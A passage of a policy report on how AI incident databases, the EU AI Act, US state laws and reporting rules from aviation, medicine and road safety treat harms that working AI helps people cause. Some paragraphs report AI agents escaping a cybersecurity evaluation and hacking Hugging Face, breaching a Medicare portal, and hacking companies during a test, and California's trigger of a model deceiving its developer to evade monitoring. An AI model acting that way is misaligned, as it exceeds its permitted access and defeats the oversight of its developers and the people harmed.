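That is hard to reconcile with the 2026 rules, under which a statistical disparity without identifiable events is an issue. One possible explanation is that YouTube's recommender is one product of one company. Atherton and McGregor tell editors dealing with aggregate harms to look for a "bounded deployment", and the recommender is a reasonable candidate, while a thousand unconnected fraud rings using a dozen different chatbots are not. If this is how editors think, a diffuse harm has a fair chance of admission when a single company's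 system produces it, and a poor one when AI helps many unconnected people cause it.

Paeth and colleagues also accept that some facts are out of reach, including whether a given harm would have happened without the AI. They don't think this should stop anyone from keeping records, since aviation and computer security have managed with similar doubts. In 2026, Sidhu and colleagues still listed among their open questions when an incident begins and ends, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people.

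### The OECD's and AIAAIC's definitions

The other collections start from different wording. The table sets out the phrases that matter most for enabling harms.

| Collection | Wording that lets them in | Wording that can keep them out |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | "to cause or facilitate harm" | a "specific event"; harm that probably wouldn't have happened "in substantially the same way" without AI |
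| OECD | "development, use or malfunction"; "directly or indirectly leads to"; "event, circumstance or series of events" | nothing specific, provided that the harm has occurred |
| AIAAIC | "known or unknown"; "loss"; "causes or potentially causes harm" | "sudden"; "becomes public" |

The OECD's definition is the broadest of the three. Perset and Aranda list four kinds of harm that make an event an incident: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights and related legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. They count financial loss as harm to property, which covers everyone the ring robs. The harm can result from an AI system's development or use as well as its malfunction.

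The bank's statistics might even qualify under the word *circumstance*, since a tenfold rise in fraud is a circumstance even if it isn't an event. Perset and Aranda also allow for smaller incidents that add up to a serious one, and for long-lasting harms.

But the definition doesn't specify how much the AI has to contribute. If the ring had used a chatbot only to fix a typo in an email it was about to send anyway, people could disagree about whether the use of AI indirectly led to the loss. Some other schemes are stricter. The AI Incident Database hosts one from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose definition of AI harm requires a direct link to the AI's behaviour.

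The OECD classifies near misses as hazards rather than incidents, so it would count the phone call that the bank clerk interrupted as a hazard, while AIID would count it as an incident. The two collections' incident totals therefore measure different things, even where the editors and the software record the same facts.

AIAAIC's definition has changed. The version quoted in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) covers a sudden event, or "trigger", that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, but doesn't mention harm. The newer version that Sidhu and colleagues quote adds that the event must cause or potentially cause harm, and keeps the word *sudden*.

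Read literally, AIAAIC's definition leaves out most diffuse harms because it requires an incident to be sudden. It would cover a call from a cloned voice, but not two years of scam emails or a debt collector's gradual expansion with the help of a chatbot. In practice it's probably less strict, because AIAAIC also covers controversies. If a newspaper exposes the debt collector, the scandal is sudden and public even though the harm was neither. The requirement that an incident be public may be the main reason enabling harms are left out, since nobody can start a controversy about AI they haven't noticed.

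### How the OECD monitor reads the news

The OECD applies its broad definition only after the most important selection has taken place. The software behind its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor considers only stories with an AI-related tag, such as machine learning, generative AI or facial recognition. A story about the cloned daughter would almost certainly have such a tag, but the story about the woman who answered an email probably wouldn't, so the software would never assess whether AI had "directly or indirectly" led to her loss.

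For stories with a tag, the monitor gives each event the most common label among its articles, so the result depends partly on how journalists framed the story. If one reporter covers the fraud ring's court case and two others use it to warn readers about what AI scams could do next, the monitor may list the fraud as a hazard.

The software adds new articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to list later ones as a separate event by mistake. A further step compares new entries with existing ones and can merge some of the duplicates. Four days is reasonable for a self-driving car crash, where the system's role is known at once, but a chatbot's role in a fraud may first come up at a trial a year later. The monitor can still pick up the trial as news, as it did with Christopher Woolcott's conviction, but it has no such later chance to pick up a fraud that never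 reaches court.

The OECD monitor is less strict than AIID about requiring an event. For example, its entry for the study of AI-written spam would be classed as an issue rather than an incident under AIID's rules. The monitor also includes many cases of misuse. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the coverage into 14 themes, including synthetic media and cyberattacks.

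The claim about malfunctions fits an earlier version of the monitor better. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the method used before November 2024, which defined an incident as an "unexpected or unintended event" that led to harm, potential harm or "deviations from expected performance". That wording plainly suggests a machine going wrong, though it didn't strictly rule out a successful scam, since the victim doesn't expect one.

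The old software had the same bias. It looked for a sentence that connected two named things in an AI incident. The OECD's example is a sentence about a Tesla on Autopilot that hit a parked car and killed a 22-year-old. It names the company, the car, the software and the victim. The classifier would have found very little to connect in a sentence about an unnamed gang using an unnamed chatbot. It found 90 per cent of the incidents in its test set, but that figure doesn't measure how well it detects kinds of incident that the test set's makers didn't think to include.

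The OECD is now relabelling its older entries with the current method. This should correct cases that the old software put in the wrong category, but it can't add cases that the software never collected. If a chart of AI misuse uses the monitor's data from both before and after November 2024, some of the change it shows probably comes from the switch in method.

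## What AI laws require companies to report

Public databases can record only what somebody has revealed, but a reporting law can require a chatbot's provider to tell the authorities what its logs show. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union required incident reports in July 2025 for *general-purpose AI*, meaning models that can write an email, a contract or a computer program. California passed a reporting law that September, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

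The provider of the fraud ring's chatbot would probably not have to report the ring under any of the European or American laws. In the EU, this is mainly because of the type of AI system it is and because nothing went wrong with it. In the American states, the harm is far too small to require a report.

### The EU's duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* AI systems to report serious incidents to the national authorities that supervise products on the market. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a lift, and others because of their intended use. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, lists those uses as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, policing, migration control, the courts and decisions about who gets essential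 services.

A general chatbot isn't on the list, so Article 73 wouldn't apply to the one that wrote the ring's emails. It would normally apply to a facial-recognition tool for the police. An officer might use such a tool to look for his former partner, who has moved to another city to get away from him. If the tool correctly finds her face in railway station footage and he then goes there and badly injures her, the injury is an enabling harm, because he caused it using accurate information from the tool.

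Her injuries are certainly serious enough. The Act recognises four groups of harm, and sets a time limit for reporting each:

- a death (10 days) or serious harm to someone's health (15 days)
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (2 days)
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights (15 days)
- serious harm to property or the environment (15 days)

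The deadline for reporting a serious incident drops to 2 days if the incident is also a *widespread infringement*, roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states. The deadline is counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and it can send an incomplete report first.

But the provider might never learn of the officer's search. The Act relies on the *deployer*, the organisation using the system, to tell the provider what it knows. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives the deployer 24 hours to do so, and transfers the provider's duties to the deployer if it can't reach the provider. This arrangement is sensible when a hospital's software misreads a scan, because the hospital can blame the software. The officer, though, has every reason to hide his search from the police force, and the force may not want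 to publicise it either.

Nobody has to report anything under Article 73 yet. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July with a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cite delays in writing technical standards and setting up national oversight. The requirement will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

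Many older systems will stay outside the rules for longer. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules cover a listed system already on the market by December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. If the police force in the example already owns its tool and doesn't substantially modify it, the provider may have no duty to report an attack in 2029.

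### What the Commission means by an incident

The Commission released its draft guidance in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none seems to have appeared. Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft, alongside the new dates from the Omnibus. The details below could change before anyone has to follow them.

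The Act describes its four groups of harm in almost the same words as the OECD, and the Commission wants the two schemes to match wherever possible. The schemes differ in what can lead to the harm. The OECD counts the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, which clearly includes use by a criminal. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms. The Act doesn't define *incident*, so whether misuse counts depends on how the authorities interpret the word.

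The Commission's draft describes an incident as an unplanned "deviation in the characteristics of performance". Its examples of incidents and malfunctions are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. It adds that the two terms overlap, and that the Act mentions malfunctions separately to emphasise their importance. This passage fits the claim that AI incident reporting favours malfunctions, although the AI Incident Database's written rules do not.

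A woman is in hospital, but the officer's tool performed as well as the provider had promised, so on this reading there was no incident.

The Commission takes a broader view of causation. It uses a *but-for test*, under which X caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without X. The Commission asks whether the harm "in its concrete form" would have occurred anyway, and a probable answer is enough. Without the tool, the officer might still have found his former partner months later by some other route, but that would have been a different attack. The tool therefore passes the test, and the Commission explicitly accepts that causation can be indirect.

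It gives four examples of indirect causation:

- Software misreads a medical image, and a doctor relies on it to make a wrong diagnosis or choose the wrong treatment.
- A credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable, and a lender refuses a loan.
- A system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.
- A recruitment system discards well-qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the rest.

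In all four examples, somebody relies on AI output that is wrong or biased. The officer also relied on the AI's output, but it was dangerous because it was correct. The passage on causation doesn't expressly exclude a case like his, but a company lawyer looking through the examples wouldn't find a similar one.

A better argument for including the officer is that his misuse is foreseeable. The Commission limits causation to cases where someone uses the system for its intended purpose or in a "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and excludes harm due to wrong and unexpected use. Police officers have looked up former partners in official databases before, so a provider could reasonably foresee that one would do it with facial recognition. Since the Commission includes foreseeable misuse, it presumably thinks that at least some misuse can lead to a serious incident.

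One way to reconcile the two passages is to look at what the provider promised. The Commission counts it as a malfunction if a system falls short of the performance described in its technical documentation, including under foreseeable misuse. If the documentation says that the tool blocks any search without a valid case number, and the officer got through with an invented one, the provider would have a malfunction to report. If the documentation describes no such check, the same search and the same attack might not be reportable. The provider with the weaker safeguards would then have less to report, which would be an odd result.

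The draft isn't entirely consistent about requiring a deviation either. In a later passage on overlaps with other laws, the Commission gives the example of a risk-scoring tool that infers people's genetic predispositions from what they buy at the pharmacy. People with certain hereditary conditions then pay higher premiums without having consented to any of this. The Commission suggests that this could be a serious incident because it breaches people's rights to privacy and equality, even though the inferences could be accurate and the tool could be doing what the insurer bought it for. So a system that works as intended can still cause a serious incident, at least when using it is itself illegal.

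Elsewhere, the Commission limits reports of rights infringements to those that interfere significantly with protected rights "on a large scale". One of its examples is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from particular ethnic backgrounds. The AI Incident Database's editors waited for a similar error, the misidentification of a Palestinian, before they recorded Israel's checkpoint software. Neither the Commission's example nor the editors' approach covers a system that recognises everyone correctly and lets the authorities follow all of them.

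The Commission's draft test for serious property damage fits physical damage better than money lost to fraud. It calls damage serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and says the damage should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. The test also considers the effect on people's livelihoods, so the loss of someone's life savings might qualify, but the draft contains no example of fraud.

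Where other EU laws already require incident reports, Article 73 of the EU AI Act often covers only breaches of fundamental rights. This limit applies to AI in medical devices and in the supply of water, gas and electricity, among others. Even if an AI malfunction directly cut off a city's power, companies would mostly report it to other authorities under other rules.

EU lawmakers can regulate AI systems that work properly but that people abuse. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans some AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems that were never intended for this if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Authorities judging the safeguards must consider foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around them. But the ban restricts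 which products companies can sell and doesn't change the definition of a serious incident.

### The EU's duty for the most capable models

Article 55 of the Act is more promising for enabling harms, and it already applies. It covers providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which means risks specific to the most advanced capabilities that could have a significant effect across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who drafted the relevant part of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that this would come to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. (The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI and hosts copies of the EU's texts.)

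These companies must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. But the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, and Article 55 is about models, the trained programs inside those systems. In its draft guidance, the Commission refers the companies to the Code of Practice, which is voluntary, and to a separate set of Commission guidelines. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists deaths, severe harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and major cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents under the Code.

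There is a fairly good case that this covers harm done by users. The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines the *use* of a model to include use by people other than its provider. Three of the four systemic risks that every signatory must assess are risks from "enabling" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For weapons and cyberattacks, the Code mentions "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which is very close to the definition of enabling harm.

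The signatories also promise to put resources into incident reporting in proportion to the incident's severity and the "degree of involvement of their model", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. That phrase implies that a model can be partly involved in a harm. The Commission's examples under Article 73 contain nothing comparable.

However, the list of systemic risks is for assessing a model in advance, so a company could argue that it doesn't determine what to report afterwards. The listed risks are also very large, and helping a criminal write polite English isn't specific to the most advanced models, since much older ones can do it. The harm to the fraud ring's 20 victims a week would therefore be hard to fit under the reporting requirement, unless one of them suffered a harm serious enough to qualify by itself.

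A case like the airline breach in Anthropic's misuse report fits much better. If attackers used a model to break into a European airline that held tens of millions of passenger records, the provider would have good reason to treat the breach as a serious incident, even if its model hadn't malfunctioned.

Under the Code, companies report information that editors of public databases usually lack. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a company has to describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. It must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

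A company still has to learn of a harm before it can report it. Signatories to the Code are supposed to check media reports, research papers and incident databases as well as their own logs, and to give users and third parties a way to report incidents. But if neither a journalist nor the provider has connected an AI-written email to a loss, a database editor and the provider could check each other's records and find no record of the harm.

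The Code does address two problems that affect public databases, lost evidence and fear of liability. Signatories recognise that information about an incident may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time they learn of it, so they agree to keep records beforehand. McGregor considers fear of liability a large part of why companies contribute so little. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the Commission repeats this in its reporting template. However, the AI Office has to respect commercial confidentiality, so a report to it won't necessarily produce a public record.

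So far, Article 55 has mainly been tested by incidents in which AI agents caused trouble without any user asking them to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. By November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

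Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required the Hugging Face hack to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it did, but that future incidents may not be reportable. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a reportable incident arguably doesn't cover the hack, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission's guidelines do include cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

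A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. In these cases, the provider's own agents did the damage and the provider had the records. A provider whose customer did the damage could more easily argue that it had nothing to report.

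### California's four triggers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to developers of *frontier models*. It defines these as general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

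As California enacted the law in September 2025, any of four things is a critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals the model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
- A *catastrophic risk* materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

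Harm done by a person using a working model would normally come under this list only if it involved a catastrophic risk. The statute defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

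The threshold excludes almost every enabling harm in the public databases. Losses in the FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025 totaled $893 million, which would fall below the threshold even if a single gang had stolen it all in one operation.

Even a theft that reached the $1 billion figure might not require a report, because a theft counts only if the model committed it without meaningful human oversight. The more closely the criminals supervised their AI, the weaker the case for a report would be. The same applies to a ransomware group that uses a model to write its code and then picks the targets itself. Weapons are the only area where the law clearly covers a person who stays in charge and gets help from AI.

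"Materially contribute" is an easier standard to meet than the but-for test, because a model could contribute materially to an attack that its user might have managed anyway. The law addresses that possibility with a separate exclusion, under which a risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

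The exclusion is reasonable because it seems unfair to hold a developer responsible when its model gives a terrorist information that was also available in a library book. Without a rule like this, a developer might have to treat every chemistry question as a possible catastrophe.

But much of the help AI gives is in making public information easier to use. Suppose everything an attacker needs is in 40 published papers, which would take him two years to find, understand and combine. A model that does this for him in an afternoon reveals nothing that wasn't already public, but without it he may have abandoned the attack. A developer could argue that the papers contain the same information, and a prosecutor could answer that 40 papers for specialists are not "substantially similar" in form to one set of instructions for a beginner. The outcome would depend on whether a court compared the individual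 facts or the complete instructions.

The law also requires little reporting of near misses. If the police arrest an attacker the day before he acts, no catastrophic harm has occurred, and the developer need not report that its model gave him expert-level help. Only a model's deception of its own developer can count as a reportable incident when nobody is hurt. An incident-database editor would probably also want to know about the arrest.

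Database editors might not find out about an incident even if it is reported, because California exempts the reports from its public-records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary from 2027, but only in anonymous and aggregated form.

### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fischer and Presta note that both laws use essentially California's definition of an incident, so the shorter deadline does little to get enabling harms reported. They also note that no AI agent's escape or hack had clearly met the definition by the end of November 2026.

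No federal law clearly requires companies to report such events. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month before writing to a general government inbox, and later apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

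In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Fischer and Presta describe the commitments as four layers of controls and audits, but find that US reporting requirements still rest largely on state law. An auditor might find a serious misuse in a company's files, but that is different from a duty to report it.

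| Rule | When it applies | Does it reach a working system that helped someone do harm? | How large must the harm be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Doubtful, because the draft guidance looks for a deviation in performance | One death or serious injury is enough, but rights breaches must be large-scale |
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Now | Probably, though nobody has tested it | Death, severe harm to health, or a major cybersecurity breach, among others |
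| California, SB 53 | Now | Clearly only for expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and not if the information was public | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| New York and Illinois | Start of 2027 | Essentially as in California | Essentially as in California |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Its commitments concern controls and audits | Not applicable |

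A ransomware gang might use a frontier model to write code that locks the computers of a European hospital, and a patient might die because the staff can't open her records. Article 73 of the EU AI Act wouldn't apply, because the gang used a general-purpose model. California's law wouldn't require a report either, because only one person died and the gang controlled the model throughout. There is a reasonable argument that Article 55 of the EU AI Act would require one. But the provider's logs would contain only the gang's requests for code, so the provider wouldn't know about the death unless somebody reported it to them.

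## What triggers a report in aviation, medicine, road safety and product safety

Other industries have spent decades deciding which deaths and injuries must be reported, and several have rules that would suit enabling harms better than the AI laws do.

The *trigger* of a reporting rule is the condition that obliges someone to file a report. Some triggers require the reporter to find a fault in the product. Others require only a suspicion that the product contributed to the harm, or only the knowledge that someone was using it at the time. Triggers that require less causal judgement capture more enabling harms, but they also produce more reports that turn out to have little to do with the product.

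*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, compares reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The industries' definitions differ on whether deliberate harm counts as an incident. The US Environmental Protection Agency describes a pesticide incident as an effect that is "not expected or intended", which fits an accidental leak much better than a deliberate poisoning. The International Atomic Energy Agency includes unauthorised acts, "malicious or non-malicious", and notes that incidents, unlike accidents, can be caused intentionally. The paper's working definition of an AI incident includes both intentional misuse and harm from a system that behaves normally.

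### Aviation's exception for injuries that other people inflict

The AI Incident Database took aviation as its model, but the international definition of an aircraft accident leaves out most harm that one person does to another. BAAI's *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, a page by Malta's air accident investigator, reproduces the definition from Annex 13 to the treaty that established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). An accident occurs if, between the first person boarding an aircraft and the last person leaving it, somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result of being in it, touching part of it or standing in its jet blast. The reporter doesn't have to find a fault, so it counts as an accident if turbulence throws a passenger against the ceiling of a sound plane and breaks her neck.

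An injury doesn't make an event an aviation accident if it is self-inflicted, due to natural causes or "inflicted by other persons". This excludes an injury caused by one passenger stabbing another. The later wording on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, also covers unmanned aircraft. If the operator of an approved drone deliberately flies it into a man's head, his injury doesn't make the event an accident, but the same injury would if a gust of wind had blown the drone into him.

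The exception for deliberate acts applies only to injuries. Serious damage to the aircraft also makes an event an accident, even if someone caused it deliberately. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a French mountainside, killing all 150 people on board. The plane had worked as designed, but the crash destroyed it. French investigators treated the crash as an accident and recommended changes in how airlines and doctors deal with pilots' mental illness. The aviation industry therefore learns from some misuse of working machines, mainly when the machine is damaged. Criminal use doesn't damage a chatbot, so a database that copied this definition would leave out nearly all enabling harms.

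UNDRR's *Air Transportation Accident*, part of a United Nations catalogue of hazards, repeats the exception, and the Hong Kong Transport and Logistics Bureau has a version in which the injury must not be "inflicted by another person". The US Federal Aviation Administration's definition, which Wei and Heim quote, has no such exception, and neither do the AI Incident Database's rules.

Aviation can make the exception for deliberate harm because governments report hijackings, sabotage and other "unlawful interference" to ICAO separately, under Annex 17 of the same treaty. AI has no international equivalent, so an AI database that excluded deliberate harm would have no other international channel for those cases.

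### Medical devices and user error

US rules on medical devices have one reporting trigger for faults and another for contributions to harm. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a manufacturer must report a malfunction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), even if nobody got hurt, when a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. A malfunction is a device's failure "to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended".

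The manufacturer must also report a death or serious injury that its device may have "caused or contributed" to. This includes any case in which the device "was or may have been a factor", and the rule lists user error alongside failure, malfunction, poor design, manufacture and labelling. For example, if a nurse types ten times the right dose into an infusion pump and the patient dies, the manufacturer must report the death even though the pump correctly delivered the dose she entered.

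The case is harder if a nurse typed the fatal dose on purpose. Murder isn't user error, but the pump was still a factor in the death, and the causes listed in the rule are only examples. Read literally, the rule covers this case. It is less clear whether the EU's draft guidance on AI incidents would cover a similar one.

Reporting a medical device event doesn't require much evidence. Under the US federal regulations in the eCFR, an importer must act on information from any source, including individuals and unpublished research, if it "reasonably suggests" that a device may have contributed to an event. A company doesn't have to report an event if a medically qualified person would reasonably conclude that the device played no part.

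### AI devices in the FDA's records

The FDA keeps these reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on devices that use AI. Although the rule covers user error, 857 of these reports (90.9 per cent) were labelled as malfunctions, compared with 77.1 per cent for devices without AI. Another 84 were labelled "injury", and two were labelled "death".

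These labels don't measure whether incident records favour malfunctions, because "malfunction" is a cause, while "injury" and "death" are outcomes. A patient injured by a user error would normally appear under "injury", and so would a patient injured by a malfunction. Companies must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody, so a large share of malfunction reports doesn't show that malfunctions caused most of the harm. None of the three labels describes a device that worked as its makers promised but that a doctor should never have relied on.

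Two products account for 63 per cent of the reports: a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319) and a home blood-glucose monitor (275). Without them, malfunctions would still make up 89 per cent of the rest, so these products don't explain the high share. Babic and colleagues point out that the two makers may simply be more diligent about reporting. (They also write that fewer than five devices account for over 98 per cent of the reports. That doesn't fit their own breakdown, in which the four largest product types make up 82 per cent.)

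Both deaths involved the glucose monitor, and the reports described both as unrelated to it. The records also lack details an investigator would need to tell a fault from misuse. For example, 73 per cent don't show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43 per cent for medical devices in general.

More detailed categories reveal more problems with how people use devices. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices, 43 of which had been recalled. They combined MAUDE with safety notices from 18 European countries and sorted the problems into 27 categories. Use-related problems were reported for 12 of the recalled devices, software problems for 11 and output problems for 10. Ren and colleagues conclude that use-related problems most often triggered recalls. A difference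 of one device is weak evidence for this, especially since a device can have several kinds of problem, but the result is very different from what one would guess from reports labelled only as malfunctions. Babic and colleagues also cite an earlier MAUDE study by Correia and colleagues, which found that user errors and the way people applied AI devices were particularly likely to cause harm.

Ren and colleagues found no matching report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Evidently, a broad trigger and a legal duty to report don't guarantee a record.

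### Medicines and the WHO-UMC categories

Drug regulators collect reports before judging whether the drug caused the harm. The FDA definition of an *adverse event*, which Wei and Heim quote, covers any harmful medical event associated with a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". The narrower term *suspected adverse reaction* requires a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event. For drugs already on sale, the FDA's rules explicitly include abuse and overdoses, whether accidental or intentional. If a manufacturer learns that someone has died by suicide using its painkillers, it has to report the death, even though the drug acted as expected at that dose.

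Assessors then grade each case. A widely used scale comes from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), a Swedish foundation that runs WHO's global database of reports. It has six categories:

| Category | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing is plausible, no disease or other drug explains the reaction, and it responds plausibly when the patient stops the drug. The reaction is a specific, recognised one, and if necessary a repeat dose has confirmed it. |
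| Probable | The timing is reasonable, another explanation is unlikely, and the reaction responds reasonably when the patient stops the drug. |
| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the reaction. |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible explanations. |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data, or is still examining it. |
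| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can complete or verify it. |

Suppose a man gets a rash three days after starting an antibiotic, while he has a virus that can also cause rashes. An assessor would probably call the link "possible". If the virus clears up but the rash lasts until he stops the antibiotic, the assessor could reasonably call it "probable".

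An AI version of this scale could keep cases that a yes-or-no test would reject. If investigators knew that the fraud ring had used a chatbot, its theft from any one victim might rate "possible", because the ring could have robbed her with a message of its own. The grade might rise if the provider banned the ring's account and the thefts promptly fell, much as a rash that fades after the last dose points to the drug. (The ring could spoil this test by switching to another chatbot.)

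A single case seldom settles whether a drug causes a reaction, so analysts also search the database for drugs and reactions that appear together unusually often. They begin with the number of reports they would expect if the drug and the reaction were unrelated:

expected reports = (reports on the drug × reports of the reaction) / all reports

UMC compares this with the number it observes, using a measure called the *information component*:

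IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

The added halves stop very rare pairs from producing extreme values. Suppose that in a database of a million reports, 2,000 mention a certain drug and 5,000 mention liver failure. The expected number of reports mentioning both is 10. If there are 40, the IC is log₂(40.5/10.5), or about 1.95, which means nearly four times as many as expected. Analysts typically select pairs for which the lower end of the IC's 95 per cent credibility interval is above zero, and then read the individual cases.

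A high IC is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction. Patients may have been taking the drug for an illness that itself damages the liver, and news about a side effect prompts people to report it. For AI, a further problem is that the method finds only imbalances between pairs. If chatbots doubled every kind of fraud, the observed and expected counts would both double and no pair would stand out. The AI Incident Database's 1,600 or so incidents are also far too few to divide among hundreds of systems and kinds of harm.

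### Automated driving in the last 30 seconds

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, bases its reporting rule on whether automated driving was switched on. A car's computer can record this, whereas an assessor may need months to decide whether a drug caused a reaction. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers a crash if the system was "engaged at any time during the period from 30 seconds immediately prior" until the end of the crash.

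The company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For systems that can do all the driving themselves, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle has to be towed away, and companies report less serious crashes monthly.

Companies have to report a crash whether or not the system was to blame. If a drunk driver hits the back of a driverless taxi at a red light and an airbag goes off, the taxi company reports the crash. If a man lets his car steer while he reads his phone and they hit a cyclist, the carmaker has to report it, even if the manual told him to watch the road. The rule applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't leave one out because the system handed control back one second before impact.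 A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts as use.

An allegation in a news story or lawsuit counts as notice even if the company hasn't verified it, so companies can't wait for proof before reporting. Late or untruthful reports can lead to fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

This trigger produces many reports of crashes in which the automation was not at fault. NHTSA cut back the requirements in 2025, explaining in a later filing that it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and focus on critical safety information. It also notes that some companies had reported driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones and vice versa, and it is working with them to correct the records. Such errors are much easier to correct than wrong opinions about what caused a crash.

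### Household injuries and crime guns

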